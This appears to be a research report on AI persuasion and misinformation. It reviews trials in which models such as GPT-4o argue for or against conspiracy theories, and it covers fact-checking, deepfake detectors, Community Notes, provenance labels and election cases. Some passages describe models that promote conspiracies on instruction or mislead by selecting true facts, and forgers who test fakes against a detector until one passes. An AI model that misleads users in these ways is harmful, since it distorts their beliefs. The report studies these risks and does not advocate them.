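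The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's summary of the *Editorial Expression of Concern*, the screening rules in the manuscript didn't match those in the published analysis. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Costello, Pennycook and Rand found the problems themselves and say a reanalysis supports their findings. Their corrected data archive, released in September 2026, contains 748 participants for the first experiment and 1,346 for the second, and still gives a reduction of about 20%. So the main result appears sound, but its exact size is less certain than the original decimals implied.

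Later work has tried the method on other beliefs. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied it to ideas rooted in centuries of prejudice. Very recent events are a harder case, because the method relies on facts and few are available.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each event, they recruited people who suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the first trial and 1,042 in the second. In both trials, talking with the AI reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. It also reduced belief by 6 points more than reading a list of the known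 facts.

That is roughly half the effect found for older conspiracy theories, although the participants and the models differed. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advice to wait for it. Early correction therefore seems possible but weaker. This limits how much detection technology can help in a fast crisis, because the best evidence may arrive only after people have made up their minds.

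Two months later, a second gunman was found on Trump's property. People who had received the AI correction about the first attempt were less likely to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk trial after an attack on a church in Michigan found no significant effect on beliefs about that attack, but found a drop of about 3 points in belief in conspiracies generally. These results leave it uncertain whether one correction protects people against the next falsehood.

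Corrections are less persuasive if someone discredits the corrector first. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a trial in which about 2,100 Americans discussed one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. The conversations were more than a quarter less persuasive for those who first read a message claiming that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Something similar happened on a larger scale in the second imagined history at the start of this report. A single message left most of the correction's effect intact, but a campaign lasting years might reduce it further.

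### The same machine arguing for and against

The strengths of persuasion and correction are hard to compare across separate trials, because believers and sceptics differ in many ways. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and were randomly assigned to an AI that argued for or against it.

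The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and had similar effects. However, arguing against the theory produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against it moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

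The researchers then told people in the second group that the AI had misled them, and in another conversation an AI rebutted the false claims. The table shows how far average belief had moved from where it started.

| Experiment | After the AI argued for the theory | After the later correction | When the AI only argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
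| Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

The correction more than reversed the false belief. But people who had heard only the case against the theory ended up believing it even less, by about 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. The falsehood may have had a lasting effect that the correction didn't remove. Or the correction may have been weaker, since it dealt with the AI's particular claims while the other conversation dealt with the theory as a whole.

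Researchers disagree about how to judge such results. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) describes a strict measure that compares how much belief a correction removes with how much remains. A correction that removes half the belief scores zero, even though it leaves people better informed. Both amounts matter to the question of order, because the belief removed shows how much a detector built late can repair, and the belief that remains shows how much harm the delay has done.

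These experiments come closest to testing whether order matters, but in all of them people heard the falsehood before the correction. A full test would add a group that heard the correction first, and would measure both groups' beliefs several weeks later. If people mostly believed whatever they had heard last, those who heard the correction second would end up better informed. That would be a poor reason to build detectors after persuasive AI, because those people would have believed the falsehood in the meantime, and outside the laboratory both tools would stay in use once both existed.

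The third experiment tested a simple safeguard, an instruction to GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. With this instruction, the model raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points, while its corrections still lowered belief by 11. The increase was smaller partly because the model often argued against the conspiracy instead of for it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. A detector that checks one claim at a time would miss that kind of deception.

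In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted conspiracies effectively when instructed to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. A developer can evidently build a capable model that favours the truth. But such a model protects people only from operators who have to use it, and the small model in Hackenburg's 2025 trials shows how cheaply others could make a persuasive model of their own.

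The experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by only about 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it. If real posting followed the same pattern, corrections would spread more readily than AI-made falsehoods, which would weaken the self-reinforcing loops that Forethought worries about. But the participants never published anything, and a committed propagandist would not share their reluctance to post.

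### Warning people first or correcting them afterwards

Psychologists have studied order more directly with ordinary written messages. They call a warning before exposure *prebunking* and a correction afterwards *debunking*. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 people true and false headlines. Different groups saw a "true" or "false" label just before each headline, alongside it, or just after it. A week later, everyone judged the headlines again without labels. Compared with people who had seen no labels, those who had seen them before the headlines made 5.7% fewer mistakes, those who had seen them alongside made 8.6% fewer, and those who had seen them afterwards made 25.3% fewer.

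Other experiments have had different results. Jolley and Douglas (2017), in *Prevention is better than cure*, gave people arguments for and against conspiracy theories about vaccines. The arguments against the theories made people more willing to vaccinate a child only when those arguments came first. Bruns and colleagues (2024) tested 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland with false claims about climate change or COVID-19. Warning people beforehand about misleading techniques and correcting the claims afterwards both helped, and the corrections helped slightly more.

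Together, these trials don't support a general rule that warning people works better than correcting them. The results may be mixed partly because the trials compare different things. Labeling a headline as false gives readers little to remember if they haven't read the headline yet, while an argument about vaccine safety can help them answer a conspiracy theory when they encounter it.

The trials also favour corrections, because everyone who saw the falsehood also saw the correction. In real life, many people who hear a rumour never hear the correction. Suppose a correction removes 80% of a false belief but reaches only a quarter of the people who hold it, while a warning prevents 30% of the belief and reaches everyone. The correction then reduces the total by 20% and the warning by 30%.

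The order of two messages is different from the order of two technologies. People can use a detector for both warnings and corrections if it exists before a lying machine. For lies people heard before the detector was built, only corrections are possible. So even if corrections always worked better than warnings, that wouldn't make it better to build the detector second.

### From one conversation to a whole society

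By a rough calculation, if one adult in ten had a conversation like those in Hackenburg's 2026 trials, the 13-point effect found there would shift the average for the whole population by only about 1.3 points, of which about 0.2 points would remain after ten months. That could still decide a close election if the conversations took place in the final week.

The number of people an AI reaches may therefore matter more than how persuasive it is. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will still see little political news even when AI is widespread, so lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult. This is reasonable for political campaigns, which have to compete for attention. It is less reassuring about general assistants, because people already consult them about health, money and the news, and they could subtly promote a viewpoint in answers that nobody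 thinks of as political.

Falsehoods could also reach more people than corrections do. The correction trials kept believers in the conversation by paying them, but few would choose to spend eight minutes with a machine that tells them they are wrong. A propagandist can disguise the machine and send it to them. However, people who use an assistant for ordinary reasons may encounter corrections they never asked for.

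Trials on individuals also leave out the effect that people have on one another. When researchers persuade one person, his family, newspaper and church keep their views and may pull him back towards his old opinion. If a lying AI persuaded the whole town, their views would have changed too. The effect of persuasion could therefore fade much faster in trials than in a society where everyone hears the same lies. This is one reason why trials in which individuals return to their earlier beliefs cannot rule out the threshold in the earlier model.

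A ten-month trial also cannot show what happens over ten years. In that time, schools might teach children how persuasive machines work, and courts might change what counts as evidence. The persuaders would respond to whatever defences people adopted.

### How accurate detectors are

People are bad at recognising lies. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), which combined results from over 24,000 judges, found they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The algorithm in von Schenk's experiment did better, at about 67%, but it was tested on statements much like those it was trained on.

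Detectors often fail when the material changes. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using large language models*, trained a model on lies about opinions, past events and future plans. It did well on new examples of the same kinds, but when they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, its accuracy fell close to guessing. A detector trained on students' lies about their weekends may therefore be no help in judging whether a minister is lying about a war.

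General language models have their own biases. In one of Markowitz and Levine's (2025) set-ups, an AI judge recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of true statements, largely because it judged most statements to be lies. Accuracy on lies alone therefore doesn't show whether a judge can tell lies from truth, since one that always answered "lie" would score 100%.

Fact-checking is easier than spotting dishonesty from wording because the software can compare a claim with outside evidence. The close agreement between AI and professional fact-checkers in Hackenburg's 2025 trials suggests that AI can already do much of this work for claims on well-documented subjects. It can do much less with a claim that nobody has investigated.

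Accurate labels also don't guarantee more accurate beliefs. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) gave 2,159 people news headlines, some with fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. It labelled most false headlines as false, but many true ones as "unsure". On average, the fact-checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and false headlines more when it labelled them "unsure". Current models with web search make fewer such mistakes, but readers may still take "unsure" to mean "possibly true".

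Detectors of synthetic images, audio and video have shown the largest drop in performance from tests to real-world material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra and colleagues (2025), collected material in 52 languages that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, freely available detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on this material than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match human forensic experts. Ordinary people are no substitute for either, since a review of 56 studies by Diel and colleagues (2024) put their accuracy at about 56%.

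Detectors of AI-written text have a mixed record. In 2023 OpenAI released one that recognised only 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. The same year, Liang and colleagues found that several detectors flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas reported that the best commercial detector made very few mistakes on medium-length and longer passages.

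Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a text is true. Most claims that AIs made in the persuasion trials were accurate, and people can write lies without AI. Knowing the origin of a picture or a paragraph helps mainly when someone has lied about that origin.

Accuracy tests also use a fixed set of fakes, while a real forger can change his. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and a forger can run it before publishing. If he makes twelve versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 72% chance that at least one will pass. In practice, similar versions would tend to fail together, which would lower that figure. Keeping the detector private would make it harder for forgers to test their fakes, but it would also prevent citizens from using it.

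### What a positive result means

The chance that a flagged statement is false depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common false statements are (the *base rate*). Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time about both true and false statements, and 5% of statements are false. Out of 1,000 statements, 50 are false, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 true ones, or about two true statements for every false one.

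The same detector becomes far more trustworthy as lies become more common.

| Share of statements that are false | False statements flagged, per 1,000 | True statements flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

If the detector is built first, while lies are still rare, most of its warnings will be false alarms, and the public may learn to ignore it before the lying machine appears. An equally accurate detector that arrives when lies are common will look much better. Early users could avoid this problem by applying the detector only where lies are already common, such as in messages from strangers asking for money.

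False alarms are more serious when people act on them. In von Schenk's experiment, 85% of the judges who bought a prediction and were told "lie" accused the writer. Half the statements in that experiment were lies, a much higher share than in most conversations.

The lie detector's results imply that it caught about 81% of lies and wrongly flagged about 47% of true statements. If only 5% of statements were lies, it would flag 40 lies and 447 true statements in every 1,000. If users accused 85% of flagged speakers, as they did in the experiment, they would accuse 34 liars and 380 honest people. Users might become more careful once they learned how rare lies were, but the experiment didn't test this. If they didn't, the tool would mostly damage the reputations of the honest speakers it was meant to protect.

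A detector is much more useful for deciding what to check. In the first example, the 90% detector flags 140 statements and passes 860, of which only five are false. An editor who investigated the 140 before accusing anyone would find 45 of the 50 lies with about a seventh of the work of checking everything.

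## What has happened with information systems in use

Since about 2022, almost anyone with a computer has been able to make a realistic fake picture, and convincing cloned voices and videos soon followed. Tools for recognising these fakes have spread more slowly, which makes this period the closest real case of pro-falsehood technology arriving first. The case is only partial, because people could always lie without AI and some defences already existed.

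### A timeline of fakes and defences

One defence, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), is a standard for attaching a signed record to a picture or video. The record lists the camera or program that made the file and any later edits. Another, Google's SynthID, is a *watermark*, a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself that software can find but people don't notice. A third, Community Notes, lets volunteers on the social network X (formerly Twitter) write short corrections to misleading posts.

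The dates of wide use in the table are rough judgements.

| Technology | Demonstrated | Released | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped video | 2016 | late 2017 | about 2020, in phone apps |
| Cloned voices | 2016 | 2017, with much better tools in 2023 | 2023 |
| Realistic pictures from a text description | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Realistic video from a text description | early 2024 | late 2024 | 2025 |
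| Software that detects fake video | 2018 | 2020 | not yet among the public |
| C2PA records | 2020, as prototypes | 2022 as a specification, 2023 in a consumer camera | partial in 2026 |
| SynthID watermark | 2023 | 2023, for some Google customers | in Google, OpenAI and Runway output by 2026 |
| Community Notes | January 2021, as a pilot | October 2022, to all American readers | 2023 |
| AI-written notes | 2024, in offline tests | September 2025 | June 2026, over half of the notes shown |
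| Chatbots that check posts on request | 2023 | March 2025, on X | 2025, though most users asked only once |

Which side came first depends on which dates one compares. The Community Notes pilot began in January 2021, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). That was more than a year before the public could use a good image generator. The C2PA specification also came out slightly before the popular generators.

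AI image generators came into effective use before the tools for tracing where images came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first consumer camera with C2PA provenance records to October 2023, and in late 2026 platforms still failed to label many AI-made pictures. For realistic images, the gap has lasted about three years so far.

One reason is that a person can use an image generator alone, while an origin record helps a reader only if the camera or AI tool attaches it, every program that handles the file keeps it, and the platform displays it. A single company that drops the record can keep readers from seeing it.

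### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Many experts expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of research on AI and elections, cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 recorded uses of AI in that year's elections. They judged that half involved no intent to deceive. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals. They also argued that people could have made the deceptive items cheaply without AI. But a list of known cases leaves out fakes shared in private messages and any that nobody recognised.

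AI adverts became common in American campaigns in 2026. By early October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 of them, worth more than $137 million. The figure for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thinks the $137 million figure is too low, because AI is hard to detect and only about a quarter of the adverts disclosed its use.

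After the vote, the estimate had reached at least $187 million. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists quoted in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the adverts had made little difference, but this was their opinion rather than a measured effect. The losses don't show whether the adverts worked, because nobody knows how those candidates would have done without them, and the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections.

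Spending is also a poor measure of deception. One advert showed Democratic politicians hiding inside a Trojan horse, which no viewer could have mistaken for news. Another showed Rebecca Cooke, a congressional candidate in Wisconsin, expressing contempt for voters in words she never said. To measure how much harm AI adverts did, a study would have to separate the two kinds and compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

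### Influence operations and fraud

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, some of which real outlets published. The number of stories doesn't measure how many people read or believed them. OpenAI can see only what its own users do, so it would miss a group that ran a free model on its own computers.

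Fakes made during wars have reached much larger audiences. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got over 6.8 million views on X, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). A larger war began in February 2026 when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the volume and reach of manipulated content as far greater than in earlier conflicts. Views are a weak measure of belief, since they include people who scrolled past the video or recognised it as fake.

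The evidence of harm is clearer in individual cases of fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters faked the firm's finance chief and several colleagues. Nobody has a reliable total for such crimes, because many victims don't report them and victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned or imitated by a person.

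The best protection against this kind of fraud may be for employees to call the finance chief back on a known number, which doesn't require a detector. This habit makes the gap less dangerous for firms that adopt it quickly, though it doesn't recover money they have already lost. Cloned voices would do wider damage if people stopped believing genuine calls, such as a warning from a hospital or a bank.

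### Do people now dismiss real recordings?

Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a guilty politician can say that a genuine one is fake. Researchers call this danger the *liar's dividend*. *When Seeing Isn't Believing*, a Jewish Exponent editorial on the 2026 midterms, warns that the technology for faking recordings could make truth deniable.

Politicians have tried to dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a true story misinformation won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but generally not among those who had seen it on video. The researchers ran these experiments before realistic AI video was common, so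 the video result may no longer hold.

The closest evidence from real posts comes from *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check a post. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts analysed, and 51.4% of these verdicts were "true". On a sample, verdicts from another company's AI model, Perplexity, matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. About half of the posts that received a true or false verdict therefore seem to have been accurate.

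This is weaker evidence for the liar's dividend than it looks. Someone who asks whether a post is true hasn't necessarily rejected it, and some users tag Grok only to mock the person who posted. Only 5% of the requests that Grok answered asked whether a picture or video was genuine. There is also no comparable record from before image generators spread, so we can't tell from the data whether doubt about true posts has grown.

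Defences against disinformation can add to this doubt. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of how people judge online news, cites earlier research in which warnings about disinformation led people to mistake true information for false. If real recordings lose credibility, campaigns against fakes may be part of the cause.

### What Community Notes achieved

Volunteers on Community Notes write notes and rate each other's. X shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to use notes to attack the other. But a note on a false claim may never appear if one side is determined to defend the claim.

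Posts clearly spread more slowly once a note appears on them. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note reduces later reposts by 46%, likes by 44%, replies by 22% and views by 14%. Results for the system as a whole are less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a study that found a 61% average reduction in the spread of misleading posts, and a later study by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

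These results may not conflict, because many notes arrive late. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, a 46% cut in the remaining 20% reduces the total by only about 9%. The average reduction across all misleading posts would be smaller still, because most never get a note.

In Wack and Warren's data, only 968 of the 29,294 posts that users questioned (3.3%) had a note on display. Many of the others were accurate and needed no correction, but Grok rated about 38% of the posts it answered as false. Even if all 968 notes were on those posts, almost nine in ten of them would have had no note.

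X also has no way to show readers that a questioned post is true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes supporting posts in this sample, but the platform's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. The system can therefore reduce belief in falsehoods but not mistaken doubt about accurate reports.

Notes seem to affect posts more than the users who posted them. Two studies, *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) and *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), state their findings in their titles. If this is right, each new falsehood needs its own correction, so note writers have to keep up with the people posting falsehoods.

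X began accepting Community Notes written by AI programs in September 2025, and Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have since increased the number of notes shown each day by 86%. Volunteers still decide which notes appear. The extra notes still left most questioned posts uncovered in Wack and Warren's sample, which dates from several months after the change began.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested such notes by running their own AI writer on X for three months. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all judged the AI's notes helpful more often than the human notes. Centrist raters scored them about 10 percentage points higher, and the advantage was smaller among strong partisans, especially on the right.

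X nevertheless displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. They did best on subjects such as medicine, where good sources already exist, but a new fake often has no such sources.

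One program, the Community Notes team's own AI writer, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. It uses Grok models. The volunteers' ratings limit what it can publish, and other groups can inspect its code or run rival writers. But an error the model makes repeatedly could affect many notes at once. Grok can also generate pictures, so the same family of models now helps make synthetic media and correct false claims.

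### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can answer in seconds, long before volunteers agree on a note. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok under any post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.6 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar Perplexity bot between February and September 2025.

Many people use Grok this way, but most do so rarely. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from the first three months and found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once. Grok's replies usually reached small audiences, while a displayed note appears to everyone who sees the post.

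Accuracy is hard to judge because professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other. In the later version of Renault and colleagues' study, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of the ratings for 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. An earlier version, based on 100 posts, had found a larger gap, with 54.5% agreement between Grok and a fact-checker and 64% between fact-checkers. Grok may therefore be close to professional standards on the posts people ask about.

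Readers cannot easily check Grok's reasoning. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Chatbots are much worse at recognising fakes than at rejecting familiar false claims. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rebutted election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. DFRLab also found that Grok made errors when users asked about the false airport video in 2025.

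Trust in these tools has begun to divide along party lines. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks usually do. But when Renault and colleagues told participants that the answer came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. If each party adopts its own checker, people could consult AI constantly and still not agree on the facts. For now the split is incomplete. Users from both parties mostly questioned posts by Republicans, and Grok and Perplexity directly contradicted each other on only 13.6% of the posts both had rated.

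### Do platforms keep and show origin labels?

Most large platforms promise to label AI-made content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine that look for the records or watermarks that AI tools attach. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested five platforms in October 2025 and found that they correctly labelled 169 of its 516 AI-made posts. When it repeated the test in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

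Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found better results that September. They made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, including 14 of 17 on Instagram. The tests used different AI tools, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but labelling seems to have improved quickly.

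These tests are easier than real life because the uploaders made no attempt to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined 400 posts they found by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a label. The deepfakes in their wider sample had a median of 160,000 views where the platform gave a count. They probably missed the best fakes, since five posts in which they found no clear signs of AI had an AI label.

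C2PA records are easy to lose, which is part of the problem. Screenshots and most upload systems remove them. In 2025 the Washington Post tested several platforms with an AI-made video. No platform kept the record, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, and only YouTube showed any notice, which viewers had to click to see. Watermarks are more durable because they are part of the picture. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still recognise the signals they were built to find.

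A C2PA record that survives can reveal that someone has altered the record or certain parts of the file, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA was not designed to determine whether content is authentic. A signed photograph could still show a staged scene, and a missing record proves nothing, because most genuine photographs have none.

Labels also do little against some kinds of persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) studied written arguments, which can persuade readers no matter who wrote them.

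Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading content without a label. This effect could offset the benefit of labelling. Suppose platforms label a third of all deepfakes, and each label reduces belief in its fake by 30 percentage points. If the absence of a label raised belief in the other two thirds by 15 points, the two effects would cancel out. With a smaller increase, labelling would still reduce belief overall. Nobody has measured both effects together on a real platform.

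### Two readings of the same years

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 review by the political scientists Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez, supports a fairly calm view of AI's effects. It argues that AI mostly reinforces existing habits and has its largest effects by making content and surveillance cheaper for groups that could previously afford little of either. It also warns that governments may build their preferred stories into AI systems.

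The evidence so far fits much of this. Production has become easier. In a 2025 audit by AI Forensics, accounts that specialise in automated posting produced over 80% of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results. But the Iranian operation and the campaign adverts are evidence of output, and don't show that it changed anyone's mind. The large effects in the persuasion trials mostly faded.

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, are more worried about slow damage. Several of them also ran the persuasion trials. They describe three processes that could strengthen each other. AI can manipulate people, people can lose skills by leaving their thinking to AI, and people and AI systems can narrow the range of ideas by learning from each other's output. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, use the term "epistemic drift" for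 a related danger from poorly designed AI systems. They cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles.

All of these processes can happen without a famous deepfake. Xinhua describes a survey in which only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five planned to use it to look into a race. Consultants have begun advising candidates on how to influence what chatbots say about them, and counting deepfakes would not reveal any resulting bias.

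The case for slow decline also has a weakness, because its supporters can explain almost any lack of visible harm by saying that the harm is diffuse. Yang and colleagues present evidence for each process but only infer the combined effect on society. They also say that AI could greatly improve how people find out what is true, though they don't expect this to happen by default.

The calm reading is mainly about elections and political opinion over months, while the worried one is about trust, skill and the quality of information over years. Both could be right if AI rarely changes votes but gradually makes people worse at judging evidence. The evidence better supports the calm reading of what has happened so far, but we can infer little from it about slower changes that few people have tried to measure.

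### Telling a harmless gap from a slow decline

A useful measure would separate suspicion from the ability to tell true reports from false ones. Suppose that in 2022 people believed 70% of true reports and 30% of false ones, a difference of 40 points. If they now believed 60% of true reports and 20% of false ones, they would be more suspicious, but the difference would still be 40 points. If they believed 60% of true reports and 40% of false ones, the difference would have halved, and they would be much worse at telling true from false.

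After a harmless gap, this difference might fall when a new kind of fake appears, then return to its old level as people adapt and protections spread. In a slow decline, each wave of fakes would leave the difference lower, even after good protections were in use, and people would become less willing to act on accurate warnings, such as an order to leave a flood zone. That willingness matters more for existential risk than the difference does, because a society can hold many silly beliefs and still respond well to a real danger.

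Slow changes are hard to detect in ordinary surveys. If AI reduced the share of people who trust accurate warnings by half a percentage point a year, two surveys of 1,000 people each would have to be about nine years apart to show a change clearly larger than sampling error. Larger or more frequent surveys would detect it sooner. Their questions would need to be equally difficult each year, and ideally the surveys would have begun before image generators spread.

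Even a full recovery would not rule out a threshold like the one in the earlier model. Several uneventful years are therefore reassuring about fakes of similar quality and number, but much less reassuring about far more persuasive ones.

### Why no study has isolated the effect of order

To measure the effect of order, researchers would need to compare societies that got the same tools in opposite orders. Companies released the main image generators to much of the world within a few months, so no country had several years of reliable labels before fake images arrived.

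Defences also spread partly in response to the problem, so if the countries with the most fakes adopt the most protection, a simple comparison will make protection look harmful. Comparing one country before and after a change is not much better, because other changes could also have affected what people believed. For example, Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the same month that all American readers began to see Community Notes. Meta later ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and also introduced notes of its own.

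A platform could run a limited experiment by delaying notes on randomly chosen posts by different lengths of time. This would show how much harm the delay does, but it would test the order of messages rather than the order of technologies, because both fakes and notes would already exist.

A company that owns both an AI video generator and a social network could come closer to testing the effect of order. It could introduce reliable labels a year before the generator in some randomly chosen regions and a year after it in others, then test people's judgement in both groups several years later. Fakes would leak between regions, making the difference look smaller than it was. The company would also have to hold back a profitable product in half its markets and knowingly leave people in the other half without labels for a year.

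## Cases from cyber security and biology

Computer attacks and engineered viruses do their damage directly, whereas a lie can contribute to a catastrophe only by changing what people believe and then what they decide. It is therefore easier to see what happens when protection against an attack or a virus comes late.

In cyber security, attackers and defenders also want the same tool. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it, so the outcome depends on who gets it first and how much they do before the others catch up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a key question for abilities like this is how far people can deploy the defensive uses before the harmful ones spread.

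### From discovery to installation

Finding a software flaw does not by itself protect anyone. Suppose an AI system finds one in a free program that thousands of websites use. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it privately to the program's *maintainers*, who look after its code. The maintainers have to write, test and release a repair, called a *patch*, and each website's operator then has to install it.

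The dangerous gap begins when an attacker can use the flaw, and it ends for each user when that user installs the patch. A bank might close it in a day, while a hospital with an old scanner might never close it. Releasing a patch can increase the danger for users who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to learn what it repairs.

Researchers who discover a software flaw usually keep it private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This custom relies on nobody else finding the same flaw in the meantime. From January 2027, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them because other models are increasingly likely to find them too, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days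 for serious bugs* (2026).

A shorter disclosure deadline makes maintainers hurry, but if they miss it, attackers learn about the flaw before it is fixed. Anthropic will therefore agree to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

### How quickly AI has become better at attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The length would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second.

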